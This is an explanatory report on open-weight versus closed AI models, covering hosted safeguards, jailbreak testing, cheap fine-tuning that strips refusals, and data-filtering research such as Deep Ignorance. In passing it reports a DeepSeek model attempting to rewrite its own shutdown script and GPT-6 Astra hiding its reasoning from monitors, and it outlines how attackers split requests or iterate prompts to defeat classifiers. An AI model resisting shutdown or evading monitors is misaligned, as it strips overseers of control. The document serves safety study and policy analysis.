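# Safety practices of open-weight AI developers and the spread of capabilities that laboratories withhold

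## Open weights, closed models and withheld capabilities

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Almost everything it can do depends on its weights, the numbers, often trillions of them, that its developer adjusts during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so outsiders can use these closed models only through the developer or its approved partners. Others release open-weight models, posting the weights online where anyone can download, run and alter them. As of December 2026, the strongest closed models are American and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. This choice determines which safeguards (measures meant to stop people from using a model for serious harm) a developer can still apply after release. It also affects how fast a dangerous ability spreads once one company has it.

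### What a download changes

A hosted chatbot sends each question to the provider's servers along with the user's account details. Software there can inspect the text first, often with a classifier, a smaller model that labels text as harmless or dangerous. If the text passes, the server splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the model's weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A second classifier may then check the answer before the user sees it. The provider can also keep records, notice when an account repeatedly asks about the same weapon in different ways, and close that account. These are service-level safeguards, which run on the provider's machines but outside the model.

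A user who downloads the weights can run the model on their own or a rented machine, where the developer has no account to close and no classifier runs unless the user installs one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, acknowledges in a risk policy of 3 December 2026 that its control over later use weakens once the weights are out and that the guardrails on its servers do not ship with them, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report for the business outlet Yicai. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails, which is how downloaded weights arrive, and in 12% with them, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) relates. This gives only a rough idea of how much the guardrails can matter, since the test concerned a model interfering with its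 own shutdown, not a person misusing it.

Released weights do retain the effects of training, including refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Users have two basic ways around it. A jailbreak is a prompt worded so that the model answers anyway. It leaves the weights unchanged and also works on hosted models, though the provider may detect and block it there. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the finished model further on a small set of new data. Companies routinely fine-tune models on their own documents, but the same method can weaken or remove refusals if the new data shows the model complying with requests it used to refuse.

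*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes the cost and effort of such changes as minimal. It also cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, often without standard tests detecting it.

Downloading a model is easier than running it. The news site Forkast reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.4-terabyte download. That fits on a portable disk, but running the model at a useful speed takes a cluster of AI chips. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models using an index that combines several tests into one score, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top, and the best that runs on a single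 graphics chip scores twenty-three below. A company, a university or anyone prepared to rent the hardware can therefore run the largest open-weight models, while a hobbyist has to use a weaker one.

### Open-weight and open-source

People often call these models "open source", usually incorrectly. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, says that anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system. It argues that this requires access to the weights, the training code and the training data, or a full description of the data where the law forbids distributing it. In May 2026, the G7's digital ministers (2026) proposed a non-binding vocabulary with four grades.

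| Grade | What the developer releases | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Weights, code to run the model, training code, all training data | Open-source |
| Open Source AI | The same, with a detailed description in place of data it cannot share | Open-source |
| Open Weights AI | Weights and code to run the model | Open-source |
| Weights Available AI | Weights and code to run the model | Restricts some uses, users or regions |

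Hardly any well-known model reaches the upper half of the table. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. A Swiss public consortium showed that full release is possible by training a national model on public supercomputers and giving away the weights, data and training code. But "open-weight" ordinarily means only that anyone can download the weights, whatever else the developer keeps back. This matters for safety because outsiders usually cannot check what a developer removed from the training data and can only test what the finished model does.

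The distinction between the two lower grades matters much more to a company's lawyers than to a criminal, because a licence cannot prevent the uses it forbids. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited.

### The developers

Three American companies dominate closed models: Anthropic with Claude, OpenAI with GPT and Google with Gemini. According to Mozilla's reading of the Artificial Analysis index, closed models held the first four places on 1 September 2026 and open models held the next four.

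Five Chinese companies lead open-weight development, following an approach that began in the United States. Meta released the weights of its first Llama model on 24 February 2023, PBS recounts, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories at first built on Llama. That dependence was brief, and a little over two years after the launch of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, then a little-known startup in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. R1 was so good and cheap that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, publishes the Qwen family, which developers around the world use. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, Z.ai makes GLM, and MiniMax names its main models with an M and a number.

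The order among the five changes from month to month and from test to test. MiniMax's M4, launched on 3 December 2026, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and up from 19 for its predecessor, M3 (IT之家, *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中*, 2026). M4 led the group with 33% on a test of changes to whole software repositories, ahead of GLM-5.4 (28%), Qwen4 Max (26%) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (25%). On a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat M4 by 68% to 56%.

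Western companies publish weights too. Meta calls its Llama models open source, and IBM does the same with Granite, but Fierce Network's *Open-weight AI vs. open-source AI* notes that the label is disputed. Mistral, in France, became known for its open-weight models, and Nvidia has the Nemotron family. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) saw Western open models making a comeback that October.

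"Closed" and "open" describe individual releases better than whole companies. Google keeps Gemini's weights private but publishes those of Gemma. Machine Brief's *The Open Source AI Definition War* classes Gemma, along with Llama and Mistral's models, as open-weight but not open-source. Baidu, a Chinese company that had followed a closed strategy, began publishing some of its flagship models. DeepSeek runs a hosted service and also publishes weights, mostly under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use.

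M4 is hard to label as open or closed. MiniMax places it at the frontier of "both Chinese and open-source models", but nobody outside the company could download it in the first days of December. MiniMax planned to publish the weights only after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hoped to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). In the meantime, Artificial Analysis lists M4 as closed.

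### Four ways of withholding a capability

A withheld capability is one that a developer has shown or reported but does not offer to the general public. Developers withhold capabilities by several methods, which fail in different ways.

The bluntest way to withhold a capability is not to release the model. Staff may still use it, and outsiders know only what the company tells them. 刘 reports that under DeepSeek's December policy, the company will not release a model if it judges the risk unacceptable.

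A developer can instead restrict access to vetted users. MiniMax plans a separate Cyber edition of M4 only for approved security research institutions, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, a directory entry that summarises the company's launch page. Anthropic did something similar in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. Because this gives people outside the company access to the capability, its safety depends on the vetting and on the users' own security.

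Under a third arrangement, everyone can use the model, but safeguards block the ability. Mozilla notes that testers scored Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol as deployed systems "with fallbacks". A fallback sends certain requests to a different, usually weaker model, so a person who asks about a guarded subject may get an answer from a model other than the one they thought they were using. The ability remains in the original model's weights, and a good enough jailbreak may reach it.

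Finally, a developer can remove or reduce the ability before release, either by data filtering, which keeps dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or by further training afterwards. MiniMax says that it reduced some cybersecurity abilities in the public version of M4. If it did so with filters on its servers rather than by changing the weights, the reduction won't apply to copies that others run once the weights are public.

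A closed developer can use all four methods and combine them, but publishing the weights rules most of them out. Vetting is ineffective when anyone can copy the file, and a block on the server affects only people who still use the server. Refusal training stays with the published weights, but fine-tuning can undo it. An open-weight developer can more dependably remove the ability or withhold the weights, though removal is less dependable when the ability is easy to train back in.

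### Why publication is final

*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. K3 was then a hosted service, so Moonshot could limit who used it. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. It can still close its own service or delete its Hugging Face page, but it cannot withdraw the copies others have downloaded. People can pass those on indefinitely, and nothing in the files lets Moonshot see who runs the model or for what purpose.

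If a provider discovers that its hosted model reveals dangerous information, it can add a filter for every user the same day. The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but anyone who downloaded the original can keep using it, and people who want the dangerous information have the most reason to do so.

Because releasing weights can't be undone, the developer also has to judge a model's safety early. The weights don't change after release, but people can do more with them as fine-tuning methods and harnesses improve (a harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts). A model that looked safe on the day of release may therefore look less safe a year later. Özcan and colleagues warn that developers may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after publishing it. They grant that as of mid-2025 nobody had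 seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but deny that this shows such models are safe. The lack of observed misuse is surely some evidence about the models of that time, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, which can do far more.

### Why developers publish anyway

Open weights have real benefits, and the clearest is privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines never has to send patient records to another company. Owners of the weights can also adapt the model to purposes that no large vendor would serve. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. It also describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on their phones without a signal. These examples involve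 small or specialised models, so they do not show that anyone needs the weights of the most capable general model available.

Cost is a better argument for large open-weight models. Any company with the hardware can host one, so hosts compete on price. Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on the Artificial Analysis index and cost 60% as much. The OECD estimates that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at launch, often at much lower cost, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. The savings are not automatic. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often, and respondents named infrastructure cost as a difficulty more often than any other.

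Open weights also help research, because outsiders can look inside a model, repeat experiments on a fixed version, and test it without the developer's permission. DeepSeek gives similar reasons for staying open. According to 刘, the company holds that publication helps academic research and economic innovation, makes models more transparent and strengthens society's defences.

Publishing a model's weights can also be good business, particularly for a company short of chips. According to Krywko, Moonshot published K3's weights because other firms' computers could serve the model to many more users than Moonshot could. US export controls have limited Chinese access to the best AI chips since October 2022, which probably makes publishing more attractive to companies in China than in California. Publishing has also won users. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used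 models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, however, and Stanford HAI considers it uncertain whether such popularity will be profitable in the long run.

All this use means that neither kind of developer can treat safety as a private matter. Even if a closed laboratory guards its own model well, anyone may be able to download one about as capable some months later. What can each kind of developer do against misuse, when one controls the servers and the other gives the weights away? What does withholding a capability achieve if others catch up?

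## How closed laboratories guard a hosted model

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can check a request at several points between the user and the answer, and can change those checks later. Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write ransomware that encrypts a hospital's files and demands payment to unlock them. Providers differ in the details, but the request would meet roughly these obstacles.

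### One request, layer by layer

The provider first checks who the user is. It knows the account's contact details, payment method and history, and for sensitive work it may also ask for proof of identity or employer details. It can refuse the person access or offer them a more restricted model. This check is weak for ordinary accounts, since a criminal can use a stolen account or someone else's name.

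An input classifier then reads the request and, ideally, the conversation so far, because a user can spread a harmful purpose over many innocent-looking messages. It estimates how likely the text is to belong to a forbidden category. If that likelihood exceeds a set threshold, the server blocks the request or sends it to a weaker model. The classifier would almost certainly catch a plain request for ransomware, but it might miss one with disguised wording or a false purpose. For this reason, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of hosted models by the nonprofit FAR.AI, advises developers not to rely on text filters alone.

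If the classifier misses a harmful request, the model may still decline because of its refusal training. After its first round of training, a model continues whatever text it receives, including a request for ransomware. Developers therefore collect harmful requests, pair each with a suitable refusal, and adjust the weights to make such refusals more probable after similar requests. In a second stage, the model produces several answers to each request, people or another model grade them against the developer's rules, and the developer adjusts the weights again to make the better-graded kinds of answer more likely. The training also has to include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer, or the model would learn to refuse any request containing an alarming word. Some developers also train the model to reason about the rules before it answers.

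This training produces only a tendency to refuse, which is weaker for requests unlike those in the training set. The tendency can still be strong. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish running its hacking benchmark on the model, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

While the model works, the provider can also monitor what the user never sees. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, and a second program can check it for signs that the model is about to comply with a harmful request. Other monitors examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it produces each word. Timm and colleagues think activation monitors are often harder to evade than text filters, because they depend on the model's own processing of what it is writing. Reasoning monitors may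 become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can hide its reasoning from them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

An output classifier then examines the answer. It has an advantage over the input classifier because working ransomware is recognizable however innocently the user asked for it. It does worse when the user asks for the program in pieces that each have an ordinary use.

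The remaining layers act after the user has received a response. The provider stores the exchange, and software or staff search the records for patterns across many requests, such as a series that each ask for one piece of a ransomware program. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced a requirement to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, partly to catch such attacks. Review comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, and it depends on what each platform allows. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that the company restricts its programme for security professionals on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that resells access to Claude, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags.

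If the review confirms misuse, the provider can ban the account. The banned person may open another one, or move to a competitor.

### What the layers add up to

Suppose the input classifier misses 10% of harmful requests, refusal training misses 20% and the output classifier misses 30%. If they fail independently, 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%, of harmful requests get past all three, compared with 10% for the best single safeguard.

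Assuming that the layers fail independently is generous, though. If 50 of every 1,000 harmful requests use a disguise that defeats all three layers, those 50 are among the input classifier's 100 misses, which leaves 50 misses among the other 950 requests. Refusal training likewise misses 150 of the 950, and the output classifier misses 250. If these remaining misses are independent, about 2 of the 950 get past all three layers. With the 50 disguised requests, 52 in 1,000 succeed, or 5.2%. This is almost nine times the first estimate, even though each layer's own miss rate is unchanged. In the worst case, every request that gets past the best layer also gets past the other two, and 10% succeed.

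In practice, safeguards share weaknesses. One company builds them all, often from overlapping examples, so a kind of request missing from those examples can get past every layer. The classifier and the model will both treat a dangerous request as legitimate if it closely resembles legitimate work. Attackers also alter a prompt until it works, which amounts to searching for a wording that defeats all the safeguards at once.

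Repeated attempts raise the chance of success even when each attempt is independent. At a 0.6% success rate, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 45% chance of at least one success. A ban after 20 attempts would reduce that to 11%. Logging and bans therefore lower the risk by limiting repeated attempts, even though they can't undo a request that has already succeeded.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of vetted defenders. Fable 5's classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

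Hacking is the hardest subject to police because defenders do much of what attackers do. Someone hired to test a company's network by breaking into it needs the same skills as a thief. In a later account of the classifiers, Anthropic divides security requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
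| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools also find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches | Allow |

The blocks in the third row are deliberate. Any classifier makes mistakes, and a stricter threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks anyway a "safety margin", and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

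In a launch test with the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, though nobody was trying to evade the safeguards. A separate bug bounty, which invited outsiders to try, produced no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour) in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief trial. SC Media reports that other outside testers had a handful of successes, including one that took Trajectory Labs five days of repeated attempts. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible and aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect before anyone can use them at scale. Later review ought to catch five days of persistent work from one account.

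### Patching, withdrawing and relaxing

Fable 5 was online for three days before Anthropic had to withdraw it. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

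During the suspension Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The withdrawal probably denied attackers very little. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, though the company had an interest in reaching that conclusion. The episode still shows that a closed developer can withdraw a model worldwide within hours. The developer cannot take back answers that users have already received, and a withdrawal also cuts off everyone using the model for honest work, in this case for almost three weeks.

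A provider that hosts its model can also start with strict safeguards, relax them later, and tighten them again if they prove too loose. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic judged that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, used the rules to generate new training data, and retrained the classifier. In tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks to another model by about 85%. After the update, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to the newer Opus 5.

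### Deciding by who is asking

Classifiers examine only the text of a request, which for much security work isn't enough to identify misuse. The same request may come from a hospital's security team or from the gang attacking the hospital. Laboratories have therefore begun to apply different safeguards to different users.

Anthropic guards its hosted model by selling it under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) confirms in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that they differ only in their safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which keeps strong safeguards in both fields. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

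As of October, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme had three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. The middle tier, Red Team Access, is for organisations, and Anthropic reviews every applicant for the highest, Specialized Access, together with the US government. Applicants describe their work and attest to their own security controls. Anthropic also considers whether someone could compel them to hand over access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Even members of the lowest tier must adopt phishing-resistant login by 15 December 2026 and stop using API keys, the reusable passwords that software uses to connect to a model. These requirements make it harder for a thief to use an approved member's access. Anthropic requires data retention, with exemptions for some customers, so that it can monitor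 members for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access.

OpenAI's version is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it describes as an "identity and trust-based framework" for verified defenders. They get more help with defensive tasks, but OpenAI says it still forbids stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing. In April 2026 the company expanded this approach and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets access. In August, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and expanded Daybreak, its wider programme of tools for defenders.

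OpenAI relied on restrictions again with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level for hacking in the company's own risk framework. According to Android Central, OpenAI limited the model at launch to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for flaws, and blocked it from creating exploits, with wider access to come later for trusted Daybreak users. Laboratories seem to use vetting to supplement blocking, and seem less willing to rely on vetting alone as models become more dangerous.

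Google tried restricted access earlier and on a smaller scale. In April 2025 it offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental cybersecurity model, to selected organisations and professionals for research. Google and other companies are also working with Anthropic on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate each jailbreak by how much it helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

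### Large differences between laboratories

Hosting a model does not by itself make it well guarded. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tested flagship models from four American companies on requests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It counted a jailbreak as universal if the same technique succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one of those fields.

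| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, estimates that an attacker with its tools could find a universal jailbreak for either of the two weaker models for under $300. Finding one for either of the other two would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists at all. The zeros are weaker evidence of security than they appear, because the test left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which are the most likely to work against strong defences. But this omission can't explain the difference between the companies, since all four models faced the same attacks.

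Timm and colleagues attribute the better results to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic deployed in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. They argue that the other companies could close the gap with publicly described methods. Newer models are not automatically more resistant to jailbreaks. Grok 4.5 no longer had the universal biological jailbreaks that an expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had a similar or greater number in every other field.

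An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok. So the strictest laboratory's safeguards mainly keep attackers from using abilities that no less guarded model has. For other abilities, the level of protection depends on the provider with the weakest safeguards.

### The cost to legitimate users

Strict safeguards most affect people whose work resembles the threat. Silicon Canals reported that within a day of Fable 5's launch, users were complaining that it sent routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer to the weaker model. One security practitioner told SecurityBrief US that terms central to defensive work, such as CVEs (the public catalogue entries for known software flaws), frequently triggered the fallback, significantly more often than Anthropic's 5% figure had suggested. That experience may well be compatible with the 5% figure, which is an average over all sessions.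 Most sessions presumably have nothing to do with security, so a specialist could trigger the safeguards many times a day without moving the average much.

Many defenders have met high refusal rates across frontier models, not only Anthropic's, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). These refusals leave defenders worse off than attackers in one respect, because attackers can lie about the purpose of a request or use a jailbreak, which a company's security team generally won't do.

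Safeguards can also reduce performance on unrelated tasks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, have identical weights, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points out that Anthropic attributed the gap, in a footnote, to cybersecurity safeguards that were triggered by tasks with no hacking in them. Because the weights are the same, the gap is a rare direct measurement of how much safeguards reduce performance.

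Anthropic said that some users of Fable 5.1 would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than before. It had commercial reasons to reduce them quickly. The founder of a company that routes requests between models said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. When a customer leaves for a less guarded model, the laboratory loses their harmless requests and its chance to notice any harmful ones.

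## What protection remains once the weights are downloaded

A person who downloads a model's weights leaves most of its safeguards behind on the provider's servers. Only the effects of training come along.

| Safeguard on a hosted model | After a download |
|---|---|
| Identity checks, vetting and bans | Gone |
| Input and output classifiers | Gone, unless the user installs some |
| Monitors on reasoning and activations | Gone, unless the user installs some |
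| Stored records and later review | Gone |
| Patches and withdrawal | Affect only people who download later |
| Refusal training | Stays in the weights, but fine-tuning reverses it cheaply |
| Gaps in knowledge from data filtering | Stay in the weights and are harder to fill |

A developer can publish a classifier alongside the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider such tools very valuable to release, although anyone who has the model can trivially disable them. Honest users have reasons to keep them on. A bank that runs an open-weight model for its customers doesn't want it to write ransomware, and a ready-made classifier saves the bank the work of building one. A criminal who runs the model on a rented machine will leave the classifier out.

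In the earlier example of layered safeguards, refusal training alone missed 20% of harmful requests, and adding classifiers cut the share that succeeded to 0.6%. A criminal who runs the model on their own machine can leave out the classifiers, so 20% of requests succeed even with the weights unchanged. Ten independent attempts then have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and no provider can close the account after the third.

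### Why refusal training is cheap to reverse

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, when it learns from trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training comes later and uses far less data, and a small change to the weights is enough to make the model refuse instead of answer. This training does not erase the knowledge of chemistry or programming that the refused answer would have drawn on, most of which the model still needs for harmless questions.

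Fine-tuning that reverses the refusals only has to change whether the model answers. It doesn't have to teach the model anything about the subject, so whoever does it needs neither expertise nor a large collection of dangerous text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues, who in 2023 described the usual effect of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. A little further training can revive those abilities.

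Little protection remains once the weights are downloaded. Casper and colleagues report that adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone even the best safety training within dozens of training steps. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after a small batch of examples, and pretraining takes many thousands of steps.

Most people who want a model without refusals don't have to fine-tune one themselves, because others have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards and posted the results. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

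Removing a model's refusals gives a user access only to what the model can already do, which may not be much if the model is weak. Researchers who want protection that still works after the weights are downloaded have therefore tried to make dangerous abilities hard to recover, or to keep the model from acquiring them.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training aims at weights that stay useful and stay safe even after someone has tried to alter them. One can write the goal as an optimisation problem:

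Choose θ to minimise the maximum of H(a(θ)) over all attacks a with cost(a) ≤ B, while keeping U(θ) ≥ U₀.

Here θ stands for the released weights, and U(θ) for the model's performance on useful work, which must not fall below U₀. An attack a turns the released weights into altered ones, a(θ), and H measures how much harm the altered model can help cause. B is the attacker's budget in money, computing time or training steps. The developer moves first, and the attacker can then study the weights for as long as they like.

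Nobody can calculate that maximum, because there are too many possible attacks. Fine-tuning alone can vary in data, length and the size of each adjustment. An attacker can also delete some of the weights, round them to fewer digits, or merge them with another model's. Researchers therefore try a limited set of attacks and report the worst result. The true maximum is at least that bad and may be far worse. A defence that survives 200 steps on one dataset may fail after 400, or after 50 on different data. Training a model to resist tampering has the same weakness, since each method prepares the model for only a narrow class of attacks.

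Defences tend to do worse in outside tests than in their inventors' own. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, whereas Casper and colleagues put the best result at around several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attack it. The gap is smaller than it sounds because each step uses many examples. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples. But several hundred steps is still very little protection, and defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

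Circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods, trains a model to scramble its internal activations on harmful subjects and leave them unchanged on harmless ones. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models protected this way on ordinary Wikipedia text, the protection quickly wore off. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its own documents could remove the safeguard without knowing it.

### Deep Ignorance

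Because safeguards added in later training had failed, O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, intervened earlier. If a model never learns a dangerous subject, it has no suppressed knowledge to revive. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied the contents of the training data.

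The researchers wanted the models to lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. To avoid working with truly dangerous material, they used a public multiple-choice test, WMDP-Bio, as a stand-in. Its questions cover subjects close to weapons work, such as virology and genetic engineering, but the answers are harmless. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

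The filter had two stages. In the first, a simple program flagged any training document that contained at least two technical terms from a list, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the relevant biology. About 91% of training documents passed without further review. In the second, a small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could examine the flagged documents and readmit those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

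The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword program flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and discarded 5.0% of documents there. Both versions discarded a great deal of harmless biology text.

On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning on the missing biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models resisted, and O'Brien and colleagues report that they did so more than ten times better than models with defences added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which had undone circuit breaking, made no difference to the filtered models. Filtering also caused no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, common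 sense and reading comprehension.

The 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. The researchers note that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, and that a few thousand more would cost very little.

Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data may still offer some protection after the weights are downloaded, because the missing text is hard to find. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and those were designed to be harmless. Material that teaches someone to make a weapon should be harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. An attacker can remove a model's refusals by training it on examples of compliance, but a filtered model must also be taught the missing knowledge. An amateur probably can't supply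 that knowledge, and the trained virologists and state laboratories that can have less need of the model's help.

A model can also use a fact it never learned if someone includes that fact in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each summary along with its question. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models blocked this use of supplied text, but fine-tuning the models and also supplying the text defeated every defence the researchers tried.

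O'Brien and colleagues answer that a person who can find the right document can read it without a model. This is a fair answer when the person needs a single fact from a short summary. It is less convincing for a long project, where a model with a search tool might find, explain and connect dozens of papers that its user couldn't understand alone. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, so a model that lacks knowledge of the field might well be a poor guide, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

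It is also uncertain how far the result applies to the models that matter most. The researchers' model has 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/400 as many as Kimi K3, and they stopped training it well short of the performance of other open models of that size. A larger model may piece together from permitted documents what the filter removed. Filtering did not work in a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and it has done poorly on narrow scientific topics.

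Filtering also doesn't seem to help against tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for behaviour that requires no precise knowledge. Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it depends on some specialised facts but also on programming skill, which developers want their models to have.

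### Moonshot's experiment with Kimi K3.1 Pro

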